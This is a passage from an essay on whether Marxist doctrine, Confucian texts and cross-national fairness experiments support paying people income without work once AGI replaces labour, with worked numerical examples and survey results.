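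Xi warned against excessive welfare partly because China was still much poorer than developed countries. But he said the warning would hold even when China was richer and the state had more to spend. Growth from AGI would therefore not remove his objection, because he also thinks generous welfare makes people idle. At the same time, he called for higher pensions and minimum allowances, and he acknowledged that new technology was harming employment and income distribution in ways the government had to address. He did not say how much welfare would be excessive.

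Xi's fellow party theorists have repeated the warning. Xie Fuzhan, in a People's Daily article that CSIS translated as *How to Understand the Significance of Promoting Common Prosperity*, criticized some countries for extending welfare beyond their level of development. Bai and Xu go further in *Original Contributions of General Secretary Xi Jinping's Important Expositions on Common Prosperity*. They call it "absurd" that people in Western welfare states can receive a share of wealth without working, and they claim that such systems turn some workers into "lazybones". They want public money to improve people's education, health and capacity to work.

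### Two meanings of unearned income

Marx condemned income without work when it came from property. He argued that owners could live on what workers produced because workers needed their permission to use the land and machines. He saw payments from society to people who do not work differently, and included one kind in his own scheme. The Soviet decree treated both people who avoided work and people who lived off renting out rooms as parasites.

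| Income | Marx's first phase | Soviet decree of 1961 | China's constitution now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent or profit from private property | Impossible, since individuals own only consumer goods | Grounds for banishment if an able owner lived on it and avoided useful work | Lawful |
| Support for people unable to work | Yes, from a common fund | Outside the decree, which covered able adults | A right when old, ill or disabled |
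| Cash for able adults who do not work | No fund for it | No such payment, and the person risked banishment | No right to it, and work is a duty |

Chinese doctrine has moved far from Marx on the first row of the table but hardly at all on the third. Xi wanted households to earn more from houses, rural land and financial assets, and he described raising villagers' property income as part of helping them prosper "through hard work". The doctrine treats income from assets as a result of effort, but sees state payments as encouraging idleness.

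This asymmetry is one reason a dividend from publicly owned capital fits the doctrine better than a tax-funded UBI. Marx mocked socialists who treated distribution as if it were independent of production, and a UBI paid out of taxes on private firms does this by leaving the machines with their owners and moving some of the money afterwards. Chinese citizens would receive a public dividend as part-owners of an economy whose basis, under Article 6, is public ownership, so officials could describe it as property income instead of welfare. Bai and Xu provide some of the language for this, arguing that distribution should include the surplus as well as pay for work, and that workers' share of the surplus should grow while public ownership steadily builds up public capital.

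The dividend would also answer the charge of exploitation better, but only after AGI. While firms still depend on workers, a state company's profits come partly from their labour, so an able person who lives on the dividend is living on other people's work. Once machines produce nearly everything, someone living on the dividend would be exploiting hardly anyone.

A citizens' dividend still fits the Marxist tradition imperfectly. Marx's first phase of communism has no such dividend, because whatever remains after deductions for the common funds goes to workers. A payment large enough to live on would also strain the Chinese rule that distribution according to work stays dominant. Bai and Xu write of a surplus for "laborers", which may not include people who have never had a job. Calling the payment a dividend instead of a benefit doesn't remove Xi's worry either, since people could lie flat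 on both.

### Marxists against work

Some Marxists have rejected productivism, the view that productive labour is the main source of social worth and the proper basis for distribution. Paul Lafargue, Marx's son-in-law, attacked it in *The Right to Be Lazy* (1880). French workers had demanded a "right to work" in the revolution of 1848, and he thought they had asked for their own misery. He noted that a knitting machine did in one minute what took a woman a hundred hours by hand, yet she worked as long as ever, as though competing with it. Lafargue proposed a law against working more than three hours a day. He did not propose paying people who did no work, so his plan is closer to a shorter working week than to UBI.

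Marx himself had gone further in a passage of his 1857–58 notebooks known as the "Fragment on Machines". He imagined production that relied so heavily on science and machinery that the worker became its supervisor. Labour time would then no longer be the main source of wealth or its measure. Capitalism would face a contradiction, because it pushes the labour needed for each product towards zero while still measuring value by labour time. Marx thought the measure of wealth would become disposable time, in which people could develop their abilities.

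The passage describes something closer to AGI than anything in the *Critique* does, and it undermines the labour certificate, since paying by the hour makes no sense when hours no longer explain output. Its authority is limited, though, because Marx left it in draft and did not set out who would receive what. Its workers also still supervise the machines, whereas AGI could do the supervising too.

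In *The Problem with Work* (2011), Kathi Weeks argues that much of the socialist tradition shared its opponents' work ethic, wanting to free workers from capitalists but keep work at the centre of life. Drawing on the feminist campaigns of the 1970s that demanded wages for housework, she argues that the wage system relies on a great deal of unpaid labour. She calls for a basic income and a thirty-hour week without loss of pay. On her account, a basic income would go largely to people who already contribute. This partly answers the reciprocity objection, but not for people who neither care for anyone nor do anything else for others.

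Robert van der Veen and Philippe Van Parijs made a more formal argument in "A Capitalist Road to Communism" (1986). They treated socialism as a means and distribution by need as part of the goal, and asked whether a society could reach the goal without socialism. It could introduce an unconditional grant high enough to cover basic needs. People could then refuse unpleasant jobs, so employers would have to improve them, pay more or automate them. As productivity rose, the grant could take a larger share of output, until almost everything was distributed by need and the remaining work was pleasant enough that people would do it anyway. If the grant's share of output measures progress toward communism, an economy producing 200 that gave everyone a UBI from the opening section's transfer of 80 would be two-fifths of the way there.

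The sociologist Erik Olin Wright replied that capitalists who dislike the taxes can stop investing or move abroad, so a society needs some control over capital before it can afford the grant. Jon Elster, a philosopher and political theorist, thought it unfair for able people to live off the labour of others, and expected most workers to see the plan as "a recipe for exploitation of the industrious by the lazy".

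Elster's objection depends on industrious people paying for the grant with their labour, so it weakens as AGI lets machines replace them. Wright's gets stronger, because the owners of the machines would control nearly all of the tax base while needing few workers. A Marxist who accepts both points has grounds for common ownership of AI but little reason to insist that everyone work.

### What communist rule left in people's attitudes

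Germany offers the best-known test of whether these doctrines changed ordinary people's views. In "Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)", Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private forces should be responsible for the financial security of groups such as the unemployed, the sick and the old. They found that East Germans were more likely to choose the state, even after controlling for income and other circumstances. The gap was wider among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. It was closing, and they calculated that it would disappear in one to two generations.

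Later work has made that result less secure. Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann (2020) showed that the future East Germany already had a larger working class than the future West Germany before the Second World War, and that about a fifth of its population left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who most disliked state control were the most likely to leave, the people who stayed would have favoured the state more than West Germans did, regardless of what the regime taught them. However, evidence from a wider area supports the original finding. In *Communism's Shadow* (2017), Grigore Pop-Eleches and Joshua Tucker found that people in formerly communist countries were more supportive of state welfare, and that support was stronger among those who had lived under communist rule for longer.

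This does not show support for income without work. East Germany guaranteed jobs and made useful work a constitutional duty, so its citizens learned to expect security from a state that also expected them to work. The German survey questions concerned help for the unemployed, the sick and the old, whom Marx's first phase of communism or full employment would have covered. People can want the state to look after anyone who cannot earn a living and still resent paying those who choose not to. On this evidence, a promise of public jobs would draw on the communist legacy more directly than a UBI would, at least while the jobs involved real work.

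## What does the Confucian tradition say about income without work?

Ancient Chinese scholars debated what a ruler owes the common people. The most influential were the Confucians, followers of Confucius (551–479 BC), whose teaching shaped government and family life in China and later in Korea, Japan and Vietnam. Mencius, in the fourth century BC, and Xunzi, in the third, developed it in different ways. These thinkers asked whether rulers should give people the means to live, who should get help first, and whether someone who grows no food may eat. None of them considered paying cash to every citizen.

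### Security before virtue

Mencius thought ordinary people could not be good until they were secure. In passage 3A3 (*Teng Wen Gong I*, Chinese Text Project, in James Legge's Victorian translation), he tells a duke that people with "a certain livelihood" will have "a fixed heart", while people without such a livelihood will stop at nothing. He says a ruler who lets them sink into crime and then punishes them has trapped them. At 1A7 he says people need enough to look after their parents, wives and children, with plenty in good years and no starvation in bad ones, and that only then should the ruler urge them to be good. The English reformers of 1834 instead made relief unpleasant so that the poor would behave better.

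Mencius, though, wanted people to have land, not rations or cash. In 3A3 he recommends dividing farmland into blocks of nine equal squares of 100 *mu*, a Chinese unit of area. Eight families each farm one square for themselves and together farm the middle one for the government, which they must finish before tending their own. Each family works 112.5 *mu* and keeps the crop from 100, a tax of one ninth. Historians doubt that such grids ever covered much of China, but the plan shows what Mencius thought a government should provide.

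In Mencius's well-field scheme, every family gets the same plot without having to prove that it is poor, so the scheme looks more like a capital dividend than poor relief. But the plot yields nothing unless the family works it. If machines farmed all nine squares, the same division would feed eight families who did no work, and Mencius's reason for it would still hold, because they would still need security to behave well.

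Mencius warns at 3A4 that people who are well fed, warmly dressed and comfortably housed, but untaught, become "almost like the beasts". He says the sage-king Shun responded by appointing a minister to teach people how to treat parents, rulers, spouses, elders and friends. Since Mencius's remedy for comfortable idleness is education, someone who follows him could accept income without work if schools and families taught people these things. He is less confident about plenty in 6A7, at least in D. C. Lau's translation, where young men are mostly lazy in good years. In Legge's translation they are mostly good.

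### The Great Unity and the even share

The best-known Confucian utopia is the Great Unity, described at the start of the *Li Yun* chapter of the Book of Rites. In Legge's translation, on the Chinese Text Project, Confucius looks back to an age when "a public and common spirit ruled all under the sky". The old had what they needed until they died, and the community maintained widows, orphans, childless men and the disabled. Able-bodied adults had "employment". They hated to leave their strength unused, but did not use it only for their own advantage.

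People in the Great Unity do not work to earn their own reward, so desert plays almost no role, but reciprocity is as strong as ever because everyone who can contribute does so gladly. The nearest modern scheme is a job guarantee combined with generous support for people who have no family or cannot work. Marx's higher phase of communism is similar, and both ideals assume that there is useful work for people to do.

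Kang Youwei, a reformer who tried to modernise the Chinese empire in the 1890s, imagined a future with much less work. In his *Book of Great Unity*, published in full only after his death in 1927, machines have cut the working day to a few hours and public institutions look after people from birth to death. Even in this society, idleness is the first of four things he forbids. He feared that people who could rely on public support would stop working and that civilisation would decay. His fear makes less sense if machines can keep production going alone, but in the society he imagined, people still had to run them.

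Advocates of a more equal China often quote passage 16.1 of the *Analects*, where Confucius says that rulers worry about uneven distribution and not about poverty, because "when distribution is even there is no poverty". In Legge's translation, printed in the bilingual *《论语》(四)中·英对照版*, rulers instead worry that people will not "keep their several places". The Chinese word, *jun*, usually means "even", but Zhu Xi, a twelfth-century scholar whose commentaries candidates for office had to learn, took it to mean that everyone gets their proper share. On that reading, a minister's large share and a farmer's small one could both be right. Because the meaning is disputed and Confucius was trying to stop two disciples from helping their master attack a neighbouring territory, I would not base a theory of distribution on the line.

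### Toil and merit

The *Guoyu*, or Discourses of the States, contains a fierce attack on ease. Henry, in *Tales From Lǔ and Qí*, dates this collection of speeches and stories to the fourth century BC. In the second book of stories from Lu, item 13, an official comes home from court, finds his widowed mother spinning, and worries that relatives will think he neglects her. She replies that the ancient kings deliberately settled their people on poor soil, because hard toil exercised their minds and made their hearts good. "Ease and idleness give rise to unrestrained behavior", she says, and people on fertile land turn out useless. She lists the daily duties of everyone from the king to the commoner, and of their wives. Confucius hears of it and tells his disciples to remember her words.

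Her case rests on what work does for the worker. She spins to keep from growing lax, so a machine that spun faster would not satisfy her. By her reasoning, an economy run by AGI would encourage laxity even more than fertile land does. However, most of the duties she lists for the upper ranks are not paid labour. They study, inspect, prepare sacrifices and review their own conduct at night. A government that followed her argument would need to keep people busy with demanding activities, but these would not have to be jobs.

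The same worry appears in *Against Luxurious Ease*, a speech from the Book of Documents reproduced by the Chinese Text Project. In it, the Duke of Zhou, whom Confucius admired, complains of sons whose parents toiled in the fields. The sons know nothing of this hardship, live at ease and tell their parents that old people are ignorant.

Two common Chinese sayings are about unearned gain. The first, *bulao'erhuo* ("to gain without labour"), is a reproach that can fall on a landlord, a swindler or an idler. Dictionaries usually trace it to a book of sayings attributed to Confucius, where getting something without toil is a compliment to an official who looks for answers close at hand. The second, *wu gong bu shou lu* ("without merit, take no stipend"), goes back to an early commentary on a poem in the Book of Odes. In the poem, a labourer asks a gentleman who neither sows nor reaps how he came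 by the grain of three hundred farms. The commentator blamed greedy officials who drew stipends without merit. Both the poem and the commentary were aimed at people living well at public expense, but today people often use the saying to turn down a gift politely. Someone brought up on it might feel awkward about accepting a basic income but not want to deny it to a neighbour.

Mencius had to defend himself against a similar charge, since he travelled between courts with a large following and lived on what rulers gave him. In *Mencius* 3B4, a disciple objects that a scholar should not eat without working. Mencius answers that the disciple would feed a carpenter, so he should also feed a man who is a good son at home and hands down the teaching of the ancient kings. The disciple says that the carpenter means to earn a living and the scholar doesn't. Mencius asks whether he would feed a man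 who smashed his roof tiles and scrawled on his walls in the hope of earning a living. The disciple says no, and Mencius concludes that he feeds people for what they achieve, not for what they intend.

This approach keeps reciprocity but, like a participation income, also counts care and study as contributions. It gives nothing to someone who contributes nothing. At 3A4 Mencius defends the same exchange on a larger scale against Xu Xing, who thought a good ruler should grow his own food. He gets Xu's follower to admit that Xu trades grain for his cap and pots, and argues that a ruler may likewise receive food from farmers in exchange for governing them.

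Xunzi is harsher. In *Xunzi* 9.1 he advises rulers to give troublemakers and shirkers a task, teach them and wait, then feed those who settle into the task and cast off those who do not. This is close to workfare. Even his provision for disabled people involves work. Chan's *Making Sense of Confucian Justice* quotes him as saying that the government should support them and find them "employment adequate to feed and clothe themselves", so that it overlooks no one.

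### Family before state

In *Social Justice and Welfare in Early Confucianism* (2022), the political theorist Joseph Chan reads Mencius as describing several layers of support, in which the family and the village provide care and mutual aid and the government helps directly when these are not enough. Mencius expected the families in each block of nine squares to keep watch together and look after one another in sickness. At 1B5 he names the people who come first for public help: old men without wives, old women without husbands, old people without children, and children without fathers. These people lack the relatives who would normally support them. Mencius does not describe them as unable to work, whereas Marx's fund is for people who cannot work.

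Later governments made laws on this pattern. Chan cites a Ming dynasty decree of 1386 that gave poor people older than eighty monthly rations of rice, wine and meat, although those who owned some farmland got no rice. Widows, widowers, orphans and solitary people received six bushels of rice a year. The Qing dynasty kept an almshouse in every district, and under its code, officials who failed to support those entitled to help faced sixty blows. Eligibility depended more on family than on fitness for work, so a widower who could still work qualified, while an able-bodied adult of working age with relatives to turn to did not.

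The Confucian order of responsibility, from self to family to state, counts against paying each individual an income. Under that order, an unemployed man whose brother has a good job should get help from his brother before the state. A monthly payment to his elderly mother might also let him feel that he no longer needs to support her. But Mencius wanted people to have enough to care for their parents, and a man with no wage and no basic income can't do that. Paying households would fit the tradition more closely, although it would also give whoever runs the household control over everyone's money.

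AGI would strain the Confucian order of support, in which people turn first to family, then to the village, and only then to the state, because families can insure their members only against misfortunes that do not hit everyone at once. If four adults share their income and each has a 5% chance of being out of work, independently of the others, all four are jobless about six times in a million. If each has a 70% chance, all four are jobless 24% of the time. Villages would fail in the same way, so in most cases people would have to turn to the state first.

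The order also applies only to relief. Mencius held that a ruler's first duties to everyone, with or without family to help them, were to allot land and keep taxes low. The best Confucian argument for a universal payment therefore presents it as a modern land allotment, which gives families the means to look after themselves.

### Enough for everyone, or more equal shares?

Chan builds these passages into a theory of justice. He starts from *gong*, or impartiality, which requires a government to care for everyone without favouritism. From this he derives three features of a just society: enough material goods for each person to live an ethically good life, education for all, and public offices and rewards based on merit. In his 2022 account, each person should have what is generally needed to live decently and to feel secure enough to pursue the ethical life. Among people below that level,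 the worst off have priority. Above it, inequality is not unjust, because more money does not make someone a better person. Chan allows that extreme inequality might still harm social harmony.

In the opening section's example, transferring 20 to the workers restored their old income of 60 and left the owners with 140. If 60 gives every worker enough, Chan's account of justice requires nothing more.

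Sungmoon Kim, another political theorist, disagrees in *In Defense of Confucian Democratic Welfarism* (2014). He accepts that the worst off have first claim but rejects the idea that inequality stops mattering once everyone has enough. He notes that Chan relies mainly on Xunzi, who argued against hereditary aristocrats that pay should follow merit and contribution instead of family background. Kim thinks it debatable whether that amounts to approving of large inequalities. On his view, the owners' 140 would still need a justification.

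I think Kim's argument is stronger than Chan's for an economy after AGI. Chan's rule on rewards is about people who hold positions because of their ability. Someone who inherits shares in an AI company holds no such position and was not selected for ability. Xunzi said that the descendants of kings and dukes should become commoners if they did not live up to their rank. Chan could answer that he does not regard unequal family background as unjust in itself, but then he would no longer be justifying the owners' income by merit.

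Chan is less clear than his phrase "sufficiency for all" suggests about whether an able person who refuses to work should get the minimum. He thinks the early Confucians expected most people to reach sufficiency by working land that the government had distributed fairly, and he denies that they wanted a "nanny state". He reserves direct help for people who cannot help themselves and have no family to turn to. When a day's labour no longer buys a day's food, far more people fit that description, so his reading can extend to mass unemployment. It does not obviously cover people who turn down useful work while some is still available.

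### Are East Asian welfare states Confucian?

Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore grew rich while spending little on welfare. Holliday (2000), in *Productivist Welfare Capitalism*, argued that they shared a distinctive model in which social policy serves economic growth. Citizens have few social rights, and governments extend those rights mainly to productive workers. Holliday's "productivist" describes government priorities, while productivism is a belief about what gives people worth, and a state can have either without the other.

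Holliday divided the five into three groups. Hong Kong mostly left welfare to the market, though it built housing for almost half its people. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan ran some universal programmes, chiefly social insurance. Singapore made people save through its Central Provident Fund, into which employees and employers each paid 20% of wages, up to a ceiling. Nobody could draw out more than what had been paid in for them, plus interest, so someone without a job built up nothing. Of the five systems, Singapore's would be the most exposed if wages disappeared.

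In the early 1990s Catherine Jones wrote of "Confucian welfare states" in East Asia, but other scholars soon objected to explaining these systems by culture. Holliday reports that White and Goodman dismissed cultural explanations as "unhelpful", and that most researchers looked to the state instead. He stressed bureaucratic politics and pressures from abroad, and treated the family's large role as something that happens to accompany productivism in East Asia. Families also provide much of the care in Italy and Spain, which have no Confucian past.

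According to Wong (2025), in *The Welfare State in East Asia*, governments in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan put industrial growth first after the Second World War and offered limited insurance through employers. Democratic elections later pushed parties to promise more welfare, and conservative parties were responsible for most of the expansion because the left was weak. Between 2000 and 2020, social spending rose from 4.5% to 14.4% of GDP in South Korea, from 8.1% to 11.9% in Taiwan and from 16.3% to 24.9% in Japan.

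Confucianism is more than two thousand years old, so it cannot explain why South Korean social spending tripled in twenty years. Some of the rise reflects ageing, which increases the cost of pensions and health care even if attitudes to welfare stay the same. But the Confucian heritage did not stop voters and parties from building large programmes, and I find the political explanation of their timing convincing. Culture may still have mattered at the start, since Wong accepts that family norms were an obstacle to government welfare.

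Researchers still disagree about how much of the old productivist model survives. Holliday (2005) acknowledged that reforms after the Asian financial crisis of the late 1990s had cast doubt on the productivist account. *Beyond the Limits of the Productivist Regime* (2020) found that governments now combine "productive" and "protective" policies in different ways, with South Korea the most balanced. Kuypers, in *The East Asian Welfare Regime*, still sees a single regional type. The surviving feature that matters most for income without work is the link between benefits and jobs. Wong notes that workers' contributions still pay for most social protection and that entitlements depend on employment. Spending on this scale shows that voters accept generous insurance, but it is weak evidence that they would accept payments to people who never contributed.

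### Confucian values today

Survey evidence is inconclusive on whether people with stronger Confucian values are more opposed to unconditional payments. Researchers can measure these values. Kim cites a 2006 study by Chong-Min Park and Doh Chull Shin in which 59% of South Koreans saw the family as the model for government. But that belief could lead people to support or oppose such payments, since a parent feeds a child who earns nothing and also scolds one who won't help. Age complicates comparisons between values and support for welfare, because older people tend to be more traditional and also gain more from public pensions, so they might support welfare strongly for reasons that have little to do with Confucius.

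The texts suggest that a survey should ask about several beliefs separately. Someone who cares most about filial duty may object to payments that bypass the family but not to a household payment. A believer in merit may object to equal amounts, and someone who thinks, like the widow in the *Guoyu*, that ease corrupts may object to any payment large enough to live on. Combining these answers into one "Confucian" score could hide all three effects. A Confucian heritage also does not rule out such payments in practice, since Macau, a mostly Chinese city, has paid its residents a yearly cash sum since 2008.

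The Chinese Communist Party, which attacked Confucius in the 1970s, now claims his tradition as one of its sources. It took the name of its earlier goal, a *xiaokang* or moderately prosperous society, from the Book of Rites, where the term describes the age after the Great Unity, when people work for their own families. In June 2023 Xi Jinping said that Chinese civilisation had moved from enriching the people to common prosperity. Bai Yunxiang's *From Enriching the People and Improving Livelihoods to Common Prosperity* expands on this by quoting Mencius on secure livelihoods and on King Wen, the model ruler who put widows and orphans first. Bai argues that the ancient ideal depended on a ruler's compassion and meant little more than freedom from want, while socialism makes it an obligation of the system and extends it to everyone.

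That is a stronger basis for paying people without jobs than anything in Xi's warnings about idleness, and Bai Yunxiang lists AI among the forces creating the wealth for common prosperity. But the measures the article praises direct extra money to rural areas, poor regions and people in difficulty. They follow King Wen's order of priority and are far from a payment to everyone.

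## Do people in different countries object to money that was not earned?

When asked about unearned income, some people will give whatever answer sounds respectable. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen, Sørensen and Tungodden, 2025) instead reports what people did with real money. It covers decisions by more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, which together hold about 80% of the world's population. *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the study in September 2026.

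### A bystander and six dollars

The economists hired workers through an online marketplace and put them in pairs. Both workers in a pair did the same job, but only one got a $6 bonus. A bystander, whom the polling firm Gallup interviewed for its 2018 World Poll, learned why that worker had won and could leave the split at $6 and $0, change it to $4.50 and $1.50, or give each worker $3. The workers were paid what the bystander decided, and the bystander gained nothing from the choice.

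Each bystander saw only one version of the problem. In the luck version a lottery picked the winner, and in the merit version the more productive worker won. The costly version also used a lottery, but the loser received only half of any money taken from the winner. The bystander could therefore leave the split at 6 and 0, or change it to 3.6 and 1.2 or to 2 and 2.

The economists score the inequality of each choice by dividing the gap between the two workers' amounts by the total. Leaving the money at 6 and 0 gives 6 / 6 = 1, moving to 4.5 and 1.5 gives 3 / 6 = 0.5, and an even split gives 0. A country's score is the average over its bystanders. If 20 out of 100 bystanders leave the money alone, 30 move 1.5 and 50 split it evenly, the country scores (20 × 1 + 30 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.35.

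Across all 60 countries, the average score was 0.366 when the winner was chosen by luck, 0.417 when sharing was costly and 0.678 when the winner had done better work, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice*. An early draft of the results put the effect of merit at 0.26 instead of 0.31, but both versions put the effect of cost at about 0.05. Merit therefore mattered five or six times as much as whether sharing destroyed half the money moved. Economists usually argue about redistribution in terms of its cost, but most bystanders seem to have cared much more about how the winner got the money. However, losing a dollar or two in an experiment is easier to ignore than a tax that drives investment abroad.

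### Norway, China and the countries in between

Almås, Cappelen and colleagues ranked the countries in an early presentation, *Fairness Across the World* (2020). In the first three columns below, 1 marks the country whose bystanders left the least inequality and 60 the country whose bystanders left the most. In the last column, 1 marks the country where merit raised the score the most. Differences of a few places mean little.

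| | Luck | Costly to correct | Merit | Effect of merit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1 | 9 | 4 |
| United States | 28 | 26 | 57 | 11 |
| Germany | 37 | 34 | 29 | 33 |
| India | 58 | 58 | 36 | 60 |
| China | 60 | 59 | 58 | 59 |

Americans ranked close to the middle in their willingness to redistribute lucky gains but were among the least willing to redistribute earned ones. In an earlier experiment by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, Americans' decisions left an average inequality score of about 0.36 when the winner was lucky and 0.56 when the winner had performed better. They accepted more inequality than Norwegians did in both cases.

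Norwegian bystanders shared out gains that came from luck but were much less eager to share earned ones. For this reason, Tungodden told Science Norway in *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that Norway "isn't an egalitarian country, it's a meritocratic country".

Surprisingly, bystanders in China and India often let a lottery winner keep everything. Compared with people in other countries, Indians redistributed a middling amount when merit decided the winnings and close to the least when luck did, so they treated the two almost alike. Chinese bystanders mostly left the money alone in both cases. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the published study, reports that majorities in both countries opposed redistributing gains from chance. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that a smaller share, 35–40%, accept such gains in China and parts of East Asia, so the exact Chinese share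 is uncertain.

The economists sort people into egalitarians, who think all inequality is unfair, meritocrats, who accept it only when the winner earned it, and libertarians, who accept it either way. Each bystander saw only one version, which isn't enough to classify an individual, so *Attitudes to inequality* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2022) estimates the shares by comparing groups. Suppose 70% of one group leave some inequality when the winner performed better, and 25% of another group do so when the winner was lucky. Then 25% of people are libertarians, 45% (the difference) are meritocrats, and the remaining 30%, who equalise even earned gains, are egalitarians. By this method, about half the world's people are meritocrats. The share is above 60% in northern Europe and North America but small in China, India and many poorer countries. Tungodden concludes that the rule "earned is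 fair, lucky is not" is a Western idea rather than a global one.

None of the three traditions explains this ranking well. A Confucian past does not predict the result on luck, since South Korea came 19th and Japan 25th, while Vietnam came 59th, next to China. France, Portugal, Jordan and Egypt all ranked in the top ten with Norway, though few people there are Protestants. Tungodden wondered whether living under a communist system had made Chinese people more accepting of inequality, but called this speculation. That would also fit Vietnam, but it does not fit India, and people in Russia and Hungary were more willing than people in Germany to share out lucky gains.

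The clearest pattern is that people in more unequal countries and regions accept more inequality. The economists cannot tell whether these attitudes sustain inequality or people get used to the inequality they see.

### Accepting luck, or refusing to interfere?

In this experiment, a bystander who does nothing leaves the most unequal possible outcome in place. Anyone who dislikes meddling with strangers' money will therefore seem to support inequality, and the method for counting fairness views will classify them as libertarian. Belguise, Huang and Mo (2023), in *Non-Meritocrats or Choice-Reluctant Meritocrats?*, suspected that this happened in China, where, by their reading of the 60-country results, merit raised the inequality score by only about 0.02.

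In a further experiment, 337 students at leading Chinese universities and 233 at elite French institutions could change how real money was split between the winner and loser of a task. Half the students saw a starting split of 12 units for the winner and none for the loser, as in the global study, and the other half saw 7 and 5. If the Chinese students favoured large gaps, those who saw 7 and 5 should have widened the gap. If they disliked interfering, they should have left both splits alone more often than the French students did.

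| | French students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that kept the starting split | 16% | 34% |
| Extra pieces for the loser under luck compared with merit, all decisions | 0.52 | 0.12 (indistinguishable from zero) |
| The same, counting only decisions that changed the split | 0.83 | 0.39 |

Chinese students kept the starting split about twice as often as French students overall, and more often whether it was 7 and 5 or 12 and 0. Almost nobody who began at 7 and 5 moved to 12 and 0, so few of the students who kept 12 and 0 can have thought it ideal. Like the French students, the Chinese students who changed the split gave more to an unlucky loser than to a less productive one. Among students who changed a 12 and 0 split, the two nationalities gave losers similar amounts.

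Belguise and colleagues added cases in which the better performer won after the researchers had given one worker extra tutoring or put an obstacle in the other's way. French and Chinese students both gave these losers more than they gave the losers of a pure lottery, although libertarians should not care about the unfair start. Both groups apparently thought an unfair contest worse than pure chance. Opponents of AI fortunes may therefore do better to talk about privileged access to data, chips or public research than about luck. Chinese students also gave the loser less than French students did when rewarding the winner destroyed money, which is evidence against the theory that the Chinese value merit mainly because it benefits society as a whole.

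The three researchers attribute the reluctance to a weak sense of political agency, meaning that people who have rarely had a say in public decisions avoid making decisions for others. Differences by family background support this. Children of small business owners were 20 percentage points less likely to keep the starting split than children of farm workers, while a father's occupation made no such difference in France. Students who kept the split were also more likely to say they had done what the researchers wanted. But the way a choice is presented can influence people in any country. Belguise and colleagues cite another experiment in which making the option to leave the money alone more prominent raised the share who chose it from 12.3% to 38.0%.

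This explanation probably covers only part of the gap. Students chose whether to act, and if interfering is harder for Chinese students, the ones who did it were presumably the most offended by the split and may not represent the rest. The questionnaires also differed, since French students had to click on the slider before moving on and Chinese students did not. Among those who began at 7 and 5, the French who acted almost all moved to 6 and 6, while the Chinese who acted generally made the split more unequal, which looks like a real difference in preference.

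With the 12 and 0 start, Chinese students kept the split about 12 percentage points more often than French ones, compared with 23 points for the 7 and 5 start. A person who switches from leaving everything with the winner to an even split lowers their own score by at most 1, so reluctance on that scale could account for roughly 0.12 of China's luck score at most. If a majority of Chinese bystanders left the money alone, that score was above 0.5, and removing 0.12 would leave it at 0.38 or higher, which is about the world average and not near Norway's score. The public may be more reluctant than elite students, though, as the behaviour of farm workers' children suggests.

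In a second comparison between Norway and China, adults in Norway and Shanghai decided whether one child should get more than another. *Fair or Unfair?*, from the Norwegian School of Economics (NHH), reports that both groups accepted inequality more readily when it reflected merit, but that this distinction mattered more in Norway. Adults in Shanghai believed more strongly that children should learn that life is not always fair, and those who believed this allowed more inequality. Here too, reluctance alone would not explain the difference, because these adults had a reason for leaving the split unequal, though not the libertarian one.

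### What Chinese respondents say

*Inequality acceptance in China* (Urban, 2025), another study by the same research centre, compares survey answers from China, the United States and Germany. Chinese respondents considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck, and also thought that work and talent did more than luck to make people rich. On both points they resembled Americans more than Germans. But support for government redistribution was much higher in China than in the United States and about the same as in Germany.

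The results from the global experiment, the student experiment and this survey are compatible, because someone may think that a lucky fortune is unfair and expect the government to do something about it, yet still not want to take six dollars from a particular stranger. Answering a survey question costs nothing and doesn't require changing an existing division of money. The student results are consistent with this explanation, since both the Chinese and the French group strongly agreed that the state is responsible for reducing income gaps.

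So Chinese respondents can be very tolerant as individuals and fairly demanding of the state. The second attitude matters more for sharing income after AGI, because a government would redistribute the income and citizens would only have to accept it. The evidence from Shanghai is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion, and none of the three studies asked about cash for people who do not work.

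Attitudes to redistribution also depend on how people think the rich got rich. *Why do we disagree about economic inequality?* (Folkestad, 2026) summarises Tungodden and Cappelen's argument that people can share the merit ideal and still disagree sharply about how much inequality to accept. Two meritocrats will disagree over a tax if one thinks the people taxed worked hard for their money and the other thinks they inherited it. In the 60-country study, people's beliefs about the sources of wealth were unrelated to how they behaved as bystanders, but the beliefs and the behaviour each predicted how much redistribution they wanted. People worldwide believed that luck plays a bigger part than merit in making some richer than others.

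Rutar (2026), in *The world's inequality paradox*, finds that the West is more meritocratic but also more sceptical of the rich. The early presentation is consistent with this, since people in richer countries put more weight on luck, family background and inborn ability. The pattern reverses on selfishness. About half of respondents worldwide agreed that the rich are rich partly because they have been more selfish, and Stockholm University's *Strong Belief that the Rich are Rich due to Selfishness* reports that agreement was highest in India and Pakistan and lowest in the United States and Canada. An Indian who lets a lottery winner keep the prize may still think that the country's richest families behaved badly. People in most countries also thought their existing inequality was unfair and wanted the government to reduce it, with the United States the most striking exception.

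### Lucky winners and idle recipients

Public support for redistributing the income from AGI may depend on whether people think the owners earned it or were lucky. In the opening section's example, AGI leaves workers with 40 and owners with 160, so the inequality score is the gap of 120 divided by the total of 200, or 0.6. Restoring the old wage bill of 60 would lower the score to 0.4, and restoring workers' old share would lower it to 0.2. A typical bystander who thought the owners had been lucky would accept a score of 0.366, which requires a transfer of about 23. One who thought the owners had earned the income would make no transfer, because they would accept a score of up to 0.678.

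This is only an illustration, because there are far more workers than owners, and people may not treat a six-dollar bonus and an AI fortune alike. But it does show how much people's reactions depend on how they believe the money was made. The founders of an AI company can say they performed better than their rivals, but someone who inherited the shares cannot, nor can a landowner whose plot turned out to be a good site for a data centre.

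Public support for taxing the owners would not settle who should get the money. Both workers in the experiment had done the job, so a Norwegian who split the lottery bonus was compensating someone who had put in the same effort but had worse luck. The experiment is therefore evidence about desert, but it tells us little about reciprocity, such as whether the same Norwegian would give money to someone who had not worked.

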